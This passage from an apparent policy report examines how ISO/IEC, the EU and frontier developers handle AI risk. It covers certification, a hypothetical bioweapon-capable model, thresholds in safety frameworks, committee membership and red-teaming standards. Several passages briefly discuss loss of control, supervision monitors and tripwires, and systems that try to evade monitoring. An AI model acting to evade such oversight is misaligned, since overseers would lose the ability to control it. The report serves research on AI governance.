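An auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. Top management must adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities. The company must then set objectives and risk criteria, make sure its staff are competent, keep records, audit itself at planned intervals and correct any problems it finds. Much of this follows a structure that ISO also uses for its standards on quality and information security.

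An annex adds 38 reference controls, such as keeping event logs or recording where training data came from. The company doesn't have to adopt them all. It compares its own measures with the list, adds others if it needs them, and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it included or excluded each control.

The guidance on these controls gives examples of harm to society, including unfair denial of loans, deepfakes that influence elections, bias in criminal justice, and self-driving cars that malfunction and kill people. It also mentions model theft as a security threat, which is relevant to catastrophic misuse as well.

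The main requirements do mention one global danger, since every organisation must determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. A management system standard can evidently name a specific danger even if most of its users have little to do with it. A similar sentence about mass-casualty misuse would have required little thought from a furniture shop with a chatbot and much more from a frontier developer, as it should. But the climate sentence is common to ISO's management system standards, so SC 42 didn't have to argue for it.

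### Impact assessment, ethics and functional safety

SC 42 has since expanded on the duty to assess effects on people. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on when and how to carry out such an assessment and what to record. It covers a system's "foreseeable applications", which could include weapons if the assessor thinks of them.

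ISO/IEC TR 24368, an overview of ethical and societal concerns, is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Sankaran (2025), in *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, summarised its principles as fairness, transparency and respect for human values. Sankaran thought ISO's AI standards were too weak where no law backs them up, and wanted mandatory risk audits and a new module on privacy, but was still thinking mainly about near-term harms.

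The work on functional safety comes closer to addressing loss of control. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system doing its job correctly, such as a sensor that stops a press when a hand gets in the way. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), is meant to help engineers use AI in such systems. This is difficult partly because training data can miss rare but critical conditions, and because a system that keeps learning drifts from the behaviour that engineers tested.

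One remedy in TR 5469 is a supervision function, a separate component that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. IEEE's superintelligence committee had wanted monitors and tripwires for much the same purpose, though it worried about systems with a reason to resist them. The risk factors in TR 5469 are mostly ordinary engineering ones, such as changing environments, hardware faults and malicious inputs from outsiders. SC 42's technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 8200, also covers how control passes between a system and its operator.

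ISO/IEC 42001 mentions national security and lists defence as a sector that might use it, but it never mentions weapons, mass casualties, loss of control or general intelligence. It lists "controllability" among the things to consider in development, without explaining it. ISO/IEC 23894 doesn't mention those four subjects either in its principles, its framework, or its lists of objectives and risk sources. Both standards therefore belong with the general risk management documents.

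### A model that can help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 is about to release a new model, and its testers find that the model can guide someone with basic biology training through making a known pathogen.

ISO/IEC 42001 did not specifically require the company to run this test. But the company's impact assessment has to cover "foreseeable misuse", and a frontier developer could hardly argue now that this misuse was unforeseeable. If the assessment omitted it, an auditor could reasonably ask why. Once the company has the result, it must take the following steps.

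| Step | What 42001 requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (6.1.4, 8.4) | Assess and document what the model's use and foreseeable misuse could do to people and societies | Which misuses are foreseeable, and who outside the company sees the result |
| Risk assessment (6.1.2, 8.2) | Assess the consequences and, where applicable, the likelihood, then compare the risk with the company's criteria | The criteria, including the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk |
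| Treatment (6.1.3, 8.3) | Choose a treatment, determine the necessary controls and write a plan | Whether to retrain the model, filter its answers, restrict access, withhold it or accept the risk |
| Approval (6.1.3) | Get designated managers to approve the plan and accept the remaining risk | Which managers, and how much risk they may accept |
| Release (control A.6.2.5) | Document a deployment plan and make sure the model meets "appropriate requirements" first | What those requirements are |
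| Reporting (controls A.3.3 and A.8.3 to A.8.5) | Let staff raise concerns and outsiders report harm, plan how to tell users about incidents, and work out any duties to report | Whether to tell anyone else, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Follow-up (8.3, 9 and 10) | Check that the treatment works, revise it if it doesn't, and correct any breach of the system | How often to check, and by what measure |

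The controls for release and reporting come from the annex, so the company could exclude them with a justification. An auditor would probably find it odd for a developer to do so.

These duties have some value because they would be uncomfortable for a company that preferred not to know about a danger. Someone has to write the danger down, a manager has to sign the record, and employees must have a way to object. The guidance also recommends protecting employees who object from reprisals.

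But two certified companies could follow the same steps and make opposite decisions. Suppose the first company's criteria forbid releasing a model that helps novices make biological weapons. It must then hold such a model back until the safeguards work. If it released the model anyway, an auditor could record a nonconformity because the company had breached its own criteria. The second company considers the risk acceptable if its terms of use forbid weapons work and a vice-president signs off. It can record that the danger is grave and still release the model once those two conditions are met.

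The second company probably also conforms to 42001. An auditor might doubt that the company's criterion separates acceptable from unacceptable risks, but the standard sets no capability level or number of deaths that the auditor could cite.

### What OpenAI's framework would require instead

A frontier safety framework starts with a list of specific dangers. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

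For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers. A model in the first gives little more help than a search engine, or gives experts a minor boost. A model reaches the second if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The model in the example would be in the second tier.

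Before release, OpenAI would test whether a model has reached a tier by running evaluations that approximate the dangerous ability. A low score on some of these can rule out that the model has reached the tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI also considers evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier only because it could not rule this out.

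OpenAI would then have to add safeguards. If the remaining risk were still too high, it would not deploy the model until further measures had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It would also have to document why it considered the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

This framework leaves much less room to overlook the danger than ISO/IEC 42001 does. But OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable and whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it calls the decision about thresholds a "holistic judgment". The framework's tiers for loss of control are also mostly exploratory, and only the part on AI self-improvement is more settled.

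OpenAI cites ISO 42001 as one of the standards that inform its approach, alongside NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This is a fairly weak claim, and it is hard to tell what difference ISO 42001 made. OpenAI goes further on information security, describing its programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards. That programme protects the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run it), so older ISO standards already help prevent catastrophic misuse. OpenAI designed its own framework to meet the requirements of a California law and a European code of practice, which probably did more than ISO 42001 to determine which dangers the framework covers.

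### The Oxford comparison

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared frontier safety frameworks with international risk standards more systematically. Its 23 authors came from Oxford, the non-profit SaferAI, the AI Standards Hub, the Standards Council of Canada and elsewhere. They read the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta had in force in 2025. They chose these frameworks because they were among the most established, and did not intend the choice as a judgement of quality.

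The paper compares the companies' published documents with ISO 31000 and 23894, and draws to a lesser extent on Guide 51 and ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It leaves out 42001 because risk management is only one part of a management system. The comparison follows the order of the risk management process: the overall system, the risk criteria, and how to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks. Because it covers only published documents, it cannot show what the companies do internally, and the paper often acknowledges that a company may do more than it has published.

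The two kinds of document have the same general outline. Both assign responsibility for risk, usually with a role for senior management, and include some role for outsiders. Both provide for comparing findings with criteria fixed in advance, reducing risks that are too high, and making updates.

The ISO/IEC standards describe how to search for risks without specifying which ones to look for, while developers' frameworks list specific risks but include little on how to search. Meta is a partial exception because it uses workshops with outside experts to look for new threats. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new and either sudden or irreversible. These criteria keep the list manageable but could exclude a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

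Several high-risk industries set their risk thresholds as probabilities. In aviation, catastrophic failures must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of flying one aircraft continuously. AI companies mostly describe a capability and a scenario they want to avoid. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies rarely explain how a capability translates into likelihood and severity, so it's unclear whether the same tier means the same level of risk for cyberattacks as for biological weapons.

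The companies have a decent excuse for describing these risks without estimating their probability. Nobody has data on AI-assisted pandemics comparable to airlines' decades of accident records, and an invented probability might be worse than an honest description. But even a rough estimate would force a company to state its assumptions, which others could then criticise.

The frameworks are more specific about what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic attached a set of deployment and security measures to each of its capability thresholds. Meta linked its thresholds to three outcomes: releasing the model, withholding it or stopping development. Some companies run a quick check for warning signs and investigate further only if they find any. The frameworks also include measures that are rare in standards like ISO/IEC 23894, such as filtering out misuse, releasing a model in stages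 and having outsiders test it.

Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommended that a future standard for frontier AI combine ISO's approach with the companies' own. The standard would take from ISO a stated definition of risk, reasons for each threshold, adequate resources, checks on whether safeguards work, and an explicit judgement about the remaining risk. It would add the companies' capability thresholds, triggers for deeper testing, outside evaluations and specific safeguards. It would also need more frequent updates, since ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

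Some of the differences are now smaller, or were smaller than the comparison suggests. According to the comparison, ISO 31000, 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly cover reporting serious incidents. The controls in 42001 do, though only in general terms. OpenAI's 2026 framework quantifies severe harm and commits the company to estimating the severity and probability of most risks it covers.

### Does a certificate show that a model is safe?

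Critics object that a standard like 42001 certifies an organisation's process rather than the safety of what it makes, and the two companies in the example show that they are right. Schiff's warning about superficial compliance also applies. A customer who sees the certificate learns that the company has risk criteria, but not what they are. The company has to share its list of necessary controls with interested parties only "as appropriate".

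Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that a general process can include specific thresholds. The standard already requires every organisation to define which risks it will not accept, so a developer could add OpenAI's tier 2 to its criteria without any change to the standard. An auditor could then check that the company ran the tests, compared the results with the tier and held the model back when the criteria required it, which would make the certificate considerably more meaningful.

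Other industries already combine general and specific standards. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 recommends using it alongside standards for particular sectors, and gives medical devices and food production as examples. A supplement for frontier developers could include tests for pathogen design, which can't reasonably go in a standard that also covers hospitals and haulage firms.

The reply shows that ISO/IEC 42001 is compatible with strict limits on dangerous models, which its critics sometimes overlook. But a developer that sets no such limits can get the same certificate as one that does. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit on catastrophic failures, and manufacturers can't choose a more convenient one. A country would first have to propose the supplement for ISO and IEC to do something similar for frontier AI.

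## Who sits on the ISO/IEC committee and how a topic reaches its programme

That proposal would go to SC 42, whose official scope, "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", is broad enough to include catastrophic risk. But someone has to sponsor the subject, which takes time and money, and a national body has to be willing to put it forward.

### An American secretariat and 75 countries

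JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, created SC 42 in 2017 at a meeting in Vladivostok. It appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair, and ISO lists his term as running until the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States at ISO, runs the secretariat. ANSI called for American volunteers in January 2018 (*National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence*), and the committee first met in Beijing that April.

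At its first meeting, in Beijing, SC 42 resolved to include "societal concerns" in its programme, which gave ethics an official place from the start. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it was responding to comments from ISO's Technical Management Board, which then approved the change. Catastrophic risk could have been covered under the same heading, but judging by Sankaran's summary, SC 42's later overview of ethical and societal concerns is mainly about near-term ones.

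The committee has grown quickly. The figures below come from an archived ISO page, Diab (2023) in *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, and the business plan.

| | December 2020 | October 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members (must vote) | 31 | 37 | 49 |
| O-members (observe) | 16 | 23 | 26 |
| Published documents | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| Projects in progress | 22 | 39 | 61 |

About a third of the member countries are developing countries. Five working groups do the drafting, and they cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational methods. SC 42 also runs six groups jointly with other committees, on testing, health, functional safety, language processing, certification and finance. In 2025 Irish experts led the groups on foundational standards and trustworthiness, an American led the one on data, and a Chinese expert led the one on computational methods.

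Editors manage the text of each project. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) reappointed people from 12 countries to 27 editing posts. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four posts each, and the United States had two, both held by the same man.

### The programme by subject

ISO/IEC JTC 1's (2024) history of the committee lists the projects that SC 42 approved, or agreed to put to a ballot, at eight plenary meetings between October 2019 and April 2023. The 2024 resolutions add those from October 2024. Together the two sources name 39 pieces of work, counting a preliminary item and the project that grew out of it as one. This is a large but incomplete sample of the programme.

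The table classifies each piece of work by the main subject of its title. Bias, explainability, transparency, privacy, ethics and environmental impact count as near-term ethics.

| Main subject | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, uses and engineering methods | 10 | Life cycle processes, knowledge engineering |
| Data | 8 | Data quality, synthetic data |
| Performance and testing | 7 | Robustness of neural networks, benchmarking |
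| Near-term ethics | 7 | Treatment of unwanted bias, explainability |
| Safety and human control | 4 | Functional safety, controllability, human oversight |
| Management and audit | 3 | ISO/IEC 42001, impact assessment |
| Mass harm, or loss of control over advanced AI | 0 | |

Some of these placements are debatable. Impact assessment could count as ethics, for example, and guidance on human-machine teams could count as human control. But nothing could reasonably be placed in the last row based on its title.

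The sorting also shows that SC 42 works mostly on data, testing and general engineering, which account for 25 of the 39 items. Ethics accounts for seven, so "near-term ethics" is a poor description of most of what the committee does. Much of the programme is groundwork that a standards committee would do for any new technology, such as agreeing on terms and working out how to measure quality.

The four items on safety and human control are the closest to catastrophic risk. SC 42 decided in 2021 to hold a ballot on a controllability project and in 2023 to hold one on guidance for human oversight. The oversight guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, reached its enquiry ballot in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The guidance covers "human control and monitoring of AI systems", which could help prevent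 loss of control if it allows for a system that tries to evade the people monitoring it.

The committee has more recently added projects on reporting AI incidents and on the risks of generative AI. Either could help with both near-term and catastrophic risks, depending on which incidents and risks the drafters include.

General intelligence appears once in the business plan. The working group on computational methods listed a "potential AGI related topic" among its ideas for five or more years ahead. Given the group's focus on methods, the topic may well be how to build such systems rather than how to keep them safe. The data group's idea for the same period was managing data stored on quantum computers. IEEE's volunteers had drafted a chapter on AGI nine years before the plan.

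### Countries vote, but companies send many of the people

SC 42 counted more than 800 experts in 2025. About 250 attend a typical plenary, half of them online. The committee doesn't publish a list of the experts' employers. Roberts and Ziosi used interviews partly because little public data exists on who proposes and drafts standards.

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) reviewed some of the experts in India's SC 42 delegation to decide whom to keep. Those reviewed included people from the engineering company ABB, the software company TCS, a technical university and a government agricultural research body, as well as two who took part in a personal capacity. Three of the experts had said they would contribute to a project but then did not respond further, so a count of experts overstates how many people do the work.

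It can also be hard to tell an expert's employer from their country. Deussen, the Microsoft standards officer who edited the risk guidance and the standard on impact assessment, appears in SC 42's records under Germany. ABB is based in Switzerland, but its Indian branch supplied the editor for India's study of guidance on generative AI applications.

Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought that large technology companies took advantage of this. A company with offices in many countries can place experts on several national mirror committees, which decide how their countries vote, and so could influence several votes at once. The interviewees were describing what they had seen, and nobody has published a count of the votes involved.

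Trade unions find this hard to match. In a presentation at a CEN and CENELEC event (2026), the union confederation said it did not have an expert for each of the European bodies' 34 members. It also complained that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. It was talking about the European system, but ISO and IEC also vote through national bodies.

Experts usually pay for their own time and travel, or their employers do. One interviewee said Big Tech pays people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some national bodies also charge for joining. ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2024) reported that Belgian environmental, social and consumer groups had asked their government to have the national body remove its barrier to entry.

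Poorer countries have a similar problem. Interviewees said members from the Global South sent smaller delegations and often abstained, which leaves richer countries with more say.

### When frontier developers and safety organisations arrived

Microsoft had someone editing a major SC 42 standard by 2022. OpenAI seems to have got involved much later. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described it as largely absent, with no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn, since it can sell its models without an SC 42 standard.

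In June 2026, OpenAI listed SC 42 in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* as one of the bodies it takes part in. It did not say when it had joined, how many people it sends or which projects they work on. Without a public list of participants' employers, there is no way to tell when other frontier developers joined either.

An international organisation can take part as a "liaison" without going through a country. Liaisons can read documents and contribute but have no vote. ISO lists 25 in the main category, including Consumers International, the trade union confederation, the OECD and UNESCO. Two of them, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, work specifically on AI. MLCommons is an engineering consortium that develops benchmarks, and SC 42 approved its liaison in October 2024. None of the 25 specialises in catastrophic risk, and the list does not include the Frontier Model Forum,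 an industry body for frontier developers.

Representatives of SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks, attended a meeting of the European AI committee in November 2025 as members of national delegations, the union newsletter reported. James Gealy, who leads SaferAI's standards work and co-wrote the Oxford comparison of safety frameworks with ISO standards, now has two roles at SC 42. He was not on the list of editors reappointed in October 2024, so 2025 is probably when he took up the first role and a safety organisation began to lead work there.

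### How an idea becomes a project

SC 42 collects ideas from national bodies, its groups' yearly plans, public workshops, liaisons and a catalogue of more than 185 uses of AI. The OECD proposed a project that is now on the programme. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, also suggests topics. In May 2025, it called on SC 42 and the sustainability subcommittee to consider work on energy-efficient or "green" AI (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025).

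A single expert can also start a project. In a report to BIS, an Indian delegate described asking the data working group to consider a project on removing personal details from AI training data. The working group recommended the idea, and SC 42 registered it as a preliminary work item, made the delegate its editor and asked for other experts. In October 2024 the committee agreed to put the topic to a proposal ballot.

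At the same meeting, SC 42 sent six proposals to a ballot, five of them despite an objection from at least one country. The United States and the United Kingdom each objected to four, and Australia and Germany each objected to two. All six proposed editors came from China, India, Japan or South Korea. The most disputed proposal, on the quality of generative AI's output, drew four objections and four abstentions, but it was on SC 42's programme by the following September.

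The United States evidently cannot keep a subject out by holding the secretariat, and a new topic does not need the support of every major AI power. The resolutions don't record why countries objected, so they may have disliked the subject, the draft or the extra work. SC 42 had said that year that it was a challenge to balance starting new projects with finishing old ones.

### A standard for testing chatbots

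ISO/IEC 42119-8 is probably the SC 42 project closest to what frontier developers do before a release. Singapore proposed it, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a government press release from Enterprise Singapore. The project will produce a technical specification rather than a full standard. James Gealy is its editor, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*.

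BSI, the British national body, published the proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*. The project covers generative AI systems that take a text prompt and return text. It is meant to make benchmarking and red teaming of these systems more consistent. Benchmarking means scoring a system against criteria fixed in advance. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try one prompt after another to find weaknesses, biases and "potential for misuse".

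The sponsors argued that existing methods are inconsistent and that industry, including model developers, is asking for a standard. They also wanted the standard to fit with the work of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They cited joint tests that a network of these institutes ran in November 2024 and February 2025. The project could strengthen the links between standards bodies and the institutes, which Roberts and Ziosi had found to be weak.

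The proposal lists the risks of false statements, toxic content, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. A company could still use the same methods to check whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, since the testers would only need to change the prompts. The project belongs to both categories under the test used earlier to sort documents.

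The project would still leave a frontier developer with a lot to decide. The sponsors planned to describe what a good assessment should cover without setting figures such as a minimum number of prompts. They also left out attacks that tamper with training data. Because the project covers only text inputs and outputs, it may be of little use for agents that operate other software, the systems that matter most for loss of control.

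The work began on 12 September 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of DIN, the German national body. The proposal must have won its ballot by then, though the tally and any objections are not public. SC 42 was due to discuss the project at its plenary in Singapore in April 2026. In June 2026, ISO listed it at the preparatory stage, with a draft from the working group, and it does not appear to have gone further by late 2026.

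Singapore's proposal also moved ahead of the testing group's own plans. In its 2025 business plan, the group had reserved the number 42119-8 for a project on testing systems that keep learning after release, which it placed five or more years away, but the number went to Singapore's proposal on chatbots. A country with a clear proposal can evidently move a subject up the programme quickly.

### The preliminary item on AI safety

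Gealy's other project at SC 42 is a preliminary work item on the "Safety of AI models, systems and applications". One of the few public sources to mention it is the notice for Z/Yen's podcast *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), which described the item as new in May 2026. Gealy spent fifteen years as an engineer testing and operating spacecraft, and the notice mentions the Challenger disaster as an inspiration for his approach to risk.

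The title is promising because it covers models, as frontier safety frameworks do, and not only the organisations that make them. But engineers also use "safety" for things like protecting workers from robot arms. SaferAI's own research covers how frontier models could increase cyber threats, so Gealy probably has severe risks in mind, but the participating experts and countries will also have views on the scope.

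The item's scope, the name of its proposer and any record of resistance to it are not public. A preliminary item can join the programme on a simple majority vote, so its existence shows only modest support. If the current 24-month limit applies, SC 42 must move the item to a proposal ballot by about spring 2028 or drop it. No such ballot seems to have taken place by late 2026.

Outsiders can't easily find out more, because ISO requires an account to read SC 42's working documents and projects in progress are confidential. Published forms don't always show who had the idea for a project. The form for one on generative AI risks, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024), lists SC 42 itself as the proposer. People who want to see the papers can apply to their national body. In Luxembourg, for example, ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) offers local businesses "privileged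 access" to SC 42's work through the national committee.

The published highlights, resolutions and business plan record no debate in SC 42 about existential risk or the dangers of frontier AI. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because these documents mostly record decisions and leave out the arguments. An expert could have proposed a project on catastrophic misuse in a working group and failed to win support without anyone outside the committee knowing.

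### How standards bodies earn money

ISO and IEC get most of their income from their national members' subscriptions and from sales of standards. National bodies also sell standards, and some charge people to join their committees. A single document can be expensive. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems.

At that price, selling one copy each to 20 frontier developers would bring in 3,180 francs, while selling one each to 10,000 organisations of all kinds would bring in 1.59 million francs. Actual sales would differ, because auditors and regulators also buy standards and large companies often pay for licences. But a document that applies to every organisation has far more potential buyers than one for frontier developers. Splitting a subject into several parts, as SC 42 has done with data quality and testing, also gives customers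 more documents to buy.

Certification fees go to the private bodies that carry out the audits because, as the think tank CEPA explains, ISO does not inspect companies or issue certificates. Clients pay more than once, since certificates need regular checks and renewal. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for parts of their AI operations.

Some organisations earn money from both selling standards and auditing companies. One is BSI, which represents Britain at ISO. In January 2026 it became the first body that Britain's accreditation service approved, under its own scheme, to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

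A standard with requirements that an auditor can check creates this business, while a technical report or guidance document does not. Such a standard also creates a need for more standards. After ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42006 for the bodies that certify companies, and has since started a framework for certification schemes and guidance on implementing 42001.

Decisions about a document don't always depend on income. In 2023, for example, SC 42 supported a request to make its standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, free.

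## Europe's AI Act standards and the separate route for general-purpose models

At SC 42, a country or a working group has to put a subject forward. In the European Union (EU), the European Commission can also request a standard to support a law. It first did so for AI in May 2023, asking for ten kinds of standard, all for AI systems with particular uses, such as sorting job applications. When the EU later adopted rules for the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission appointed independent experts to fill in the details instead of asking a standards committee. The experts wrote a Code of Practice, which covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

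### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. Most of its detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and medical devices.

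Harmonised standards spell out these requirements. They are European standards that the Commission has requested, checked and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one, the authorities must presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the European Ombudsman noted in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that using one can in practice be the only way to show compliance.

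A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act deals with it in a separate chapter. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could affect society as a whole. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Suppose a software company builds a tool for screening job applications on top of a general-purpose model. The tool is a high-risk system, so the company has to address the risk that the tool unfairly rejects women. The model's developer is responsible for the risk that the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

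### The Commission's ten requests

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent them its standardisation request in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. Two years later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request with one that matched the final law but kept the same ten items.

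| Item | Article of the Act | What the standards should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | A continuous process for finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life |
| Data | 10 | The quality and governance of the data used to build a system |
| Record-keeping | 12 | Automatic logs of what a system does |
| Transparency | 13 | Information for the organisations that use a system |
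| Human oversight | 14 | Ways for people to monitor, override or stop a system |
| Accuracy | 15 | Choosing, measuring and declaring how well a system does its task |
| Robustness | 15 | Coping with errors, faults and unexpected conditions |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Resisting attacks on a system or its data |
| Quality management | 17 | The provider's internal processes, including monitoring after sale |
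| Conformity assessment | 43 | How the provider or an outside body checks that a system complies |

The Commission asked for standards that would eliminate or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also mentioned democracy, the rule of law and the environment as interests the Act protects.

Several items in the request could help prevent a catastrophe. The Act's article on human oversight calls for a stop button or something similar, and the Act classifies a system that helps run a power grid as high-risk because many people could die if it failed. But the request does not mention weapons of mass destruction or systems that resist control. Under the test used earlier to sort documents, the items on risk management, oversight, robustness and cybersecurity belong to both categories, and most of the others are closer to near-term ethics.

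Two details of the request would have made it hard to add more about catastrophic risk. The Commission limited the risks to those arising from a system's design and development "in view of their intended purpose", and a hiring tool's intended purpose does not include designing pathogens. The Commission also wanted the standards to reflect the state of the art, which it defined as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings. That doesn't necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage", and most work on loss of control could fairly be described that way.

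The request allowed JTC 21 to start other projects. In autumn 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a list of several dozen work items, on subjects from terminology to bias. But the ten requested items were already late, so there was little time for anything else.

### Why ISO's standards did not fit

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as its standard on quality management. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, quotes an anonymous member of both JTC 21 and SC 42 who described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to do so. The argument over whether to adopt it delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest.

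The Commission objected mainly to ISO's idea of risk. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it wrote that ISO understands risk as "organisational risk", whereas the Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, had concluded in 2023 that "important elements" of the international work were not fully aligned with the Act. Another reason, according to Hallensleben, was that 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act covers products.

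The anonymous expert objected to ISO's definition more strongly, saying it would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". This is a little unfair to ISO 42001, which requires companies to consider harm to others. But the standard lets them decide how much that harm counts, and a law that protects people from companies can hardly let the companies decide that.

ISO and IEC already had a definition of risk that would have suited the Commission. Their safety guide, Guide 51, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, almost exactly as the Act does. According to the expert, nobody at SC 42 had challenged the organisational definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

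The Act's definition of risk is also better suited to catastrophic risk, because it includes harm to victims and not only the company's losses. This definition has long been normal in product safety, so the Commission didn't choose it with catastrophic risk in mind.

### The European risk management standard

JTC 21 began its own risk management standard in April 2024. The draft, prEN 18228, sets out a process for providers of AI systems to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes the standard's subject as "risks to health, safety and fundamental rights". DIN, the German national standards body, adds on its project page that the standard is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

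Much of this wording closely follows ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. JTC 21 therefore preferred the part of ISO's work that came from product safety to the part that came from corporate management.

The Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and leaves the details to standards. Like ISO 14971, the draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it does not specify acceptable levels. Two providers could therefore set different limits, as they can under 42001, but under the draft they must define those limits in terms of harm to people.

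One of the draft's editors is James Gealy of SaferAI, who also edits SC 42's project on testing chatbots, as Z/Yen notes. Gealy specializes in the risks of frontier models, but although he helped write Europe's main AI risk standard, he could not focus it on those risks because the Commission had asked for a standard on high-risk systems.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles or whose colleagues had described them as involved. It added a few others from sources such as conference pages, for a total of 143.

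Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half the corporate representatives were European, but most European companies had only one. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each, and Amazon had two. The report does not name OpenAI or Anthropic among the companies represented on the committee.

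The sample relies on what people say about themselves online, and the group could not confirm every case. Consultants and company staff may be more likely than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. The group saw no reason to expect this bias but could not check for it. The Commission said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the search missed at least 57 of them.

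If there were exactly 200 experts, the corporate share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 missing experts worked for a company or consultancy, to 68%, if all of them did.

A later survey by the committee itself gave a different result. In March 2025 its task group on inclusiveness, which the European Trade Union Confederation leads, sent the experts a questionnaire. The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that, according to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It did not say how many people had replied, and some of the "independents" may be people whom the campaigners counted as consultants. A year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still in the majority.

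The available membership lists for national committees support the campaigners' claims. Companies hold more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, which help decide how their countries vote. The British committee had 89 members, two of them from civil society.

Head counts may also understate the influence of large companies, because few members have time to contribute much. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. One expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

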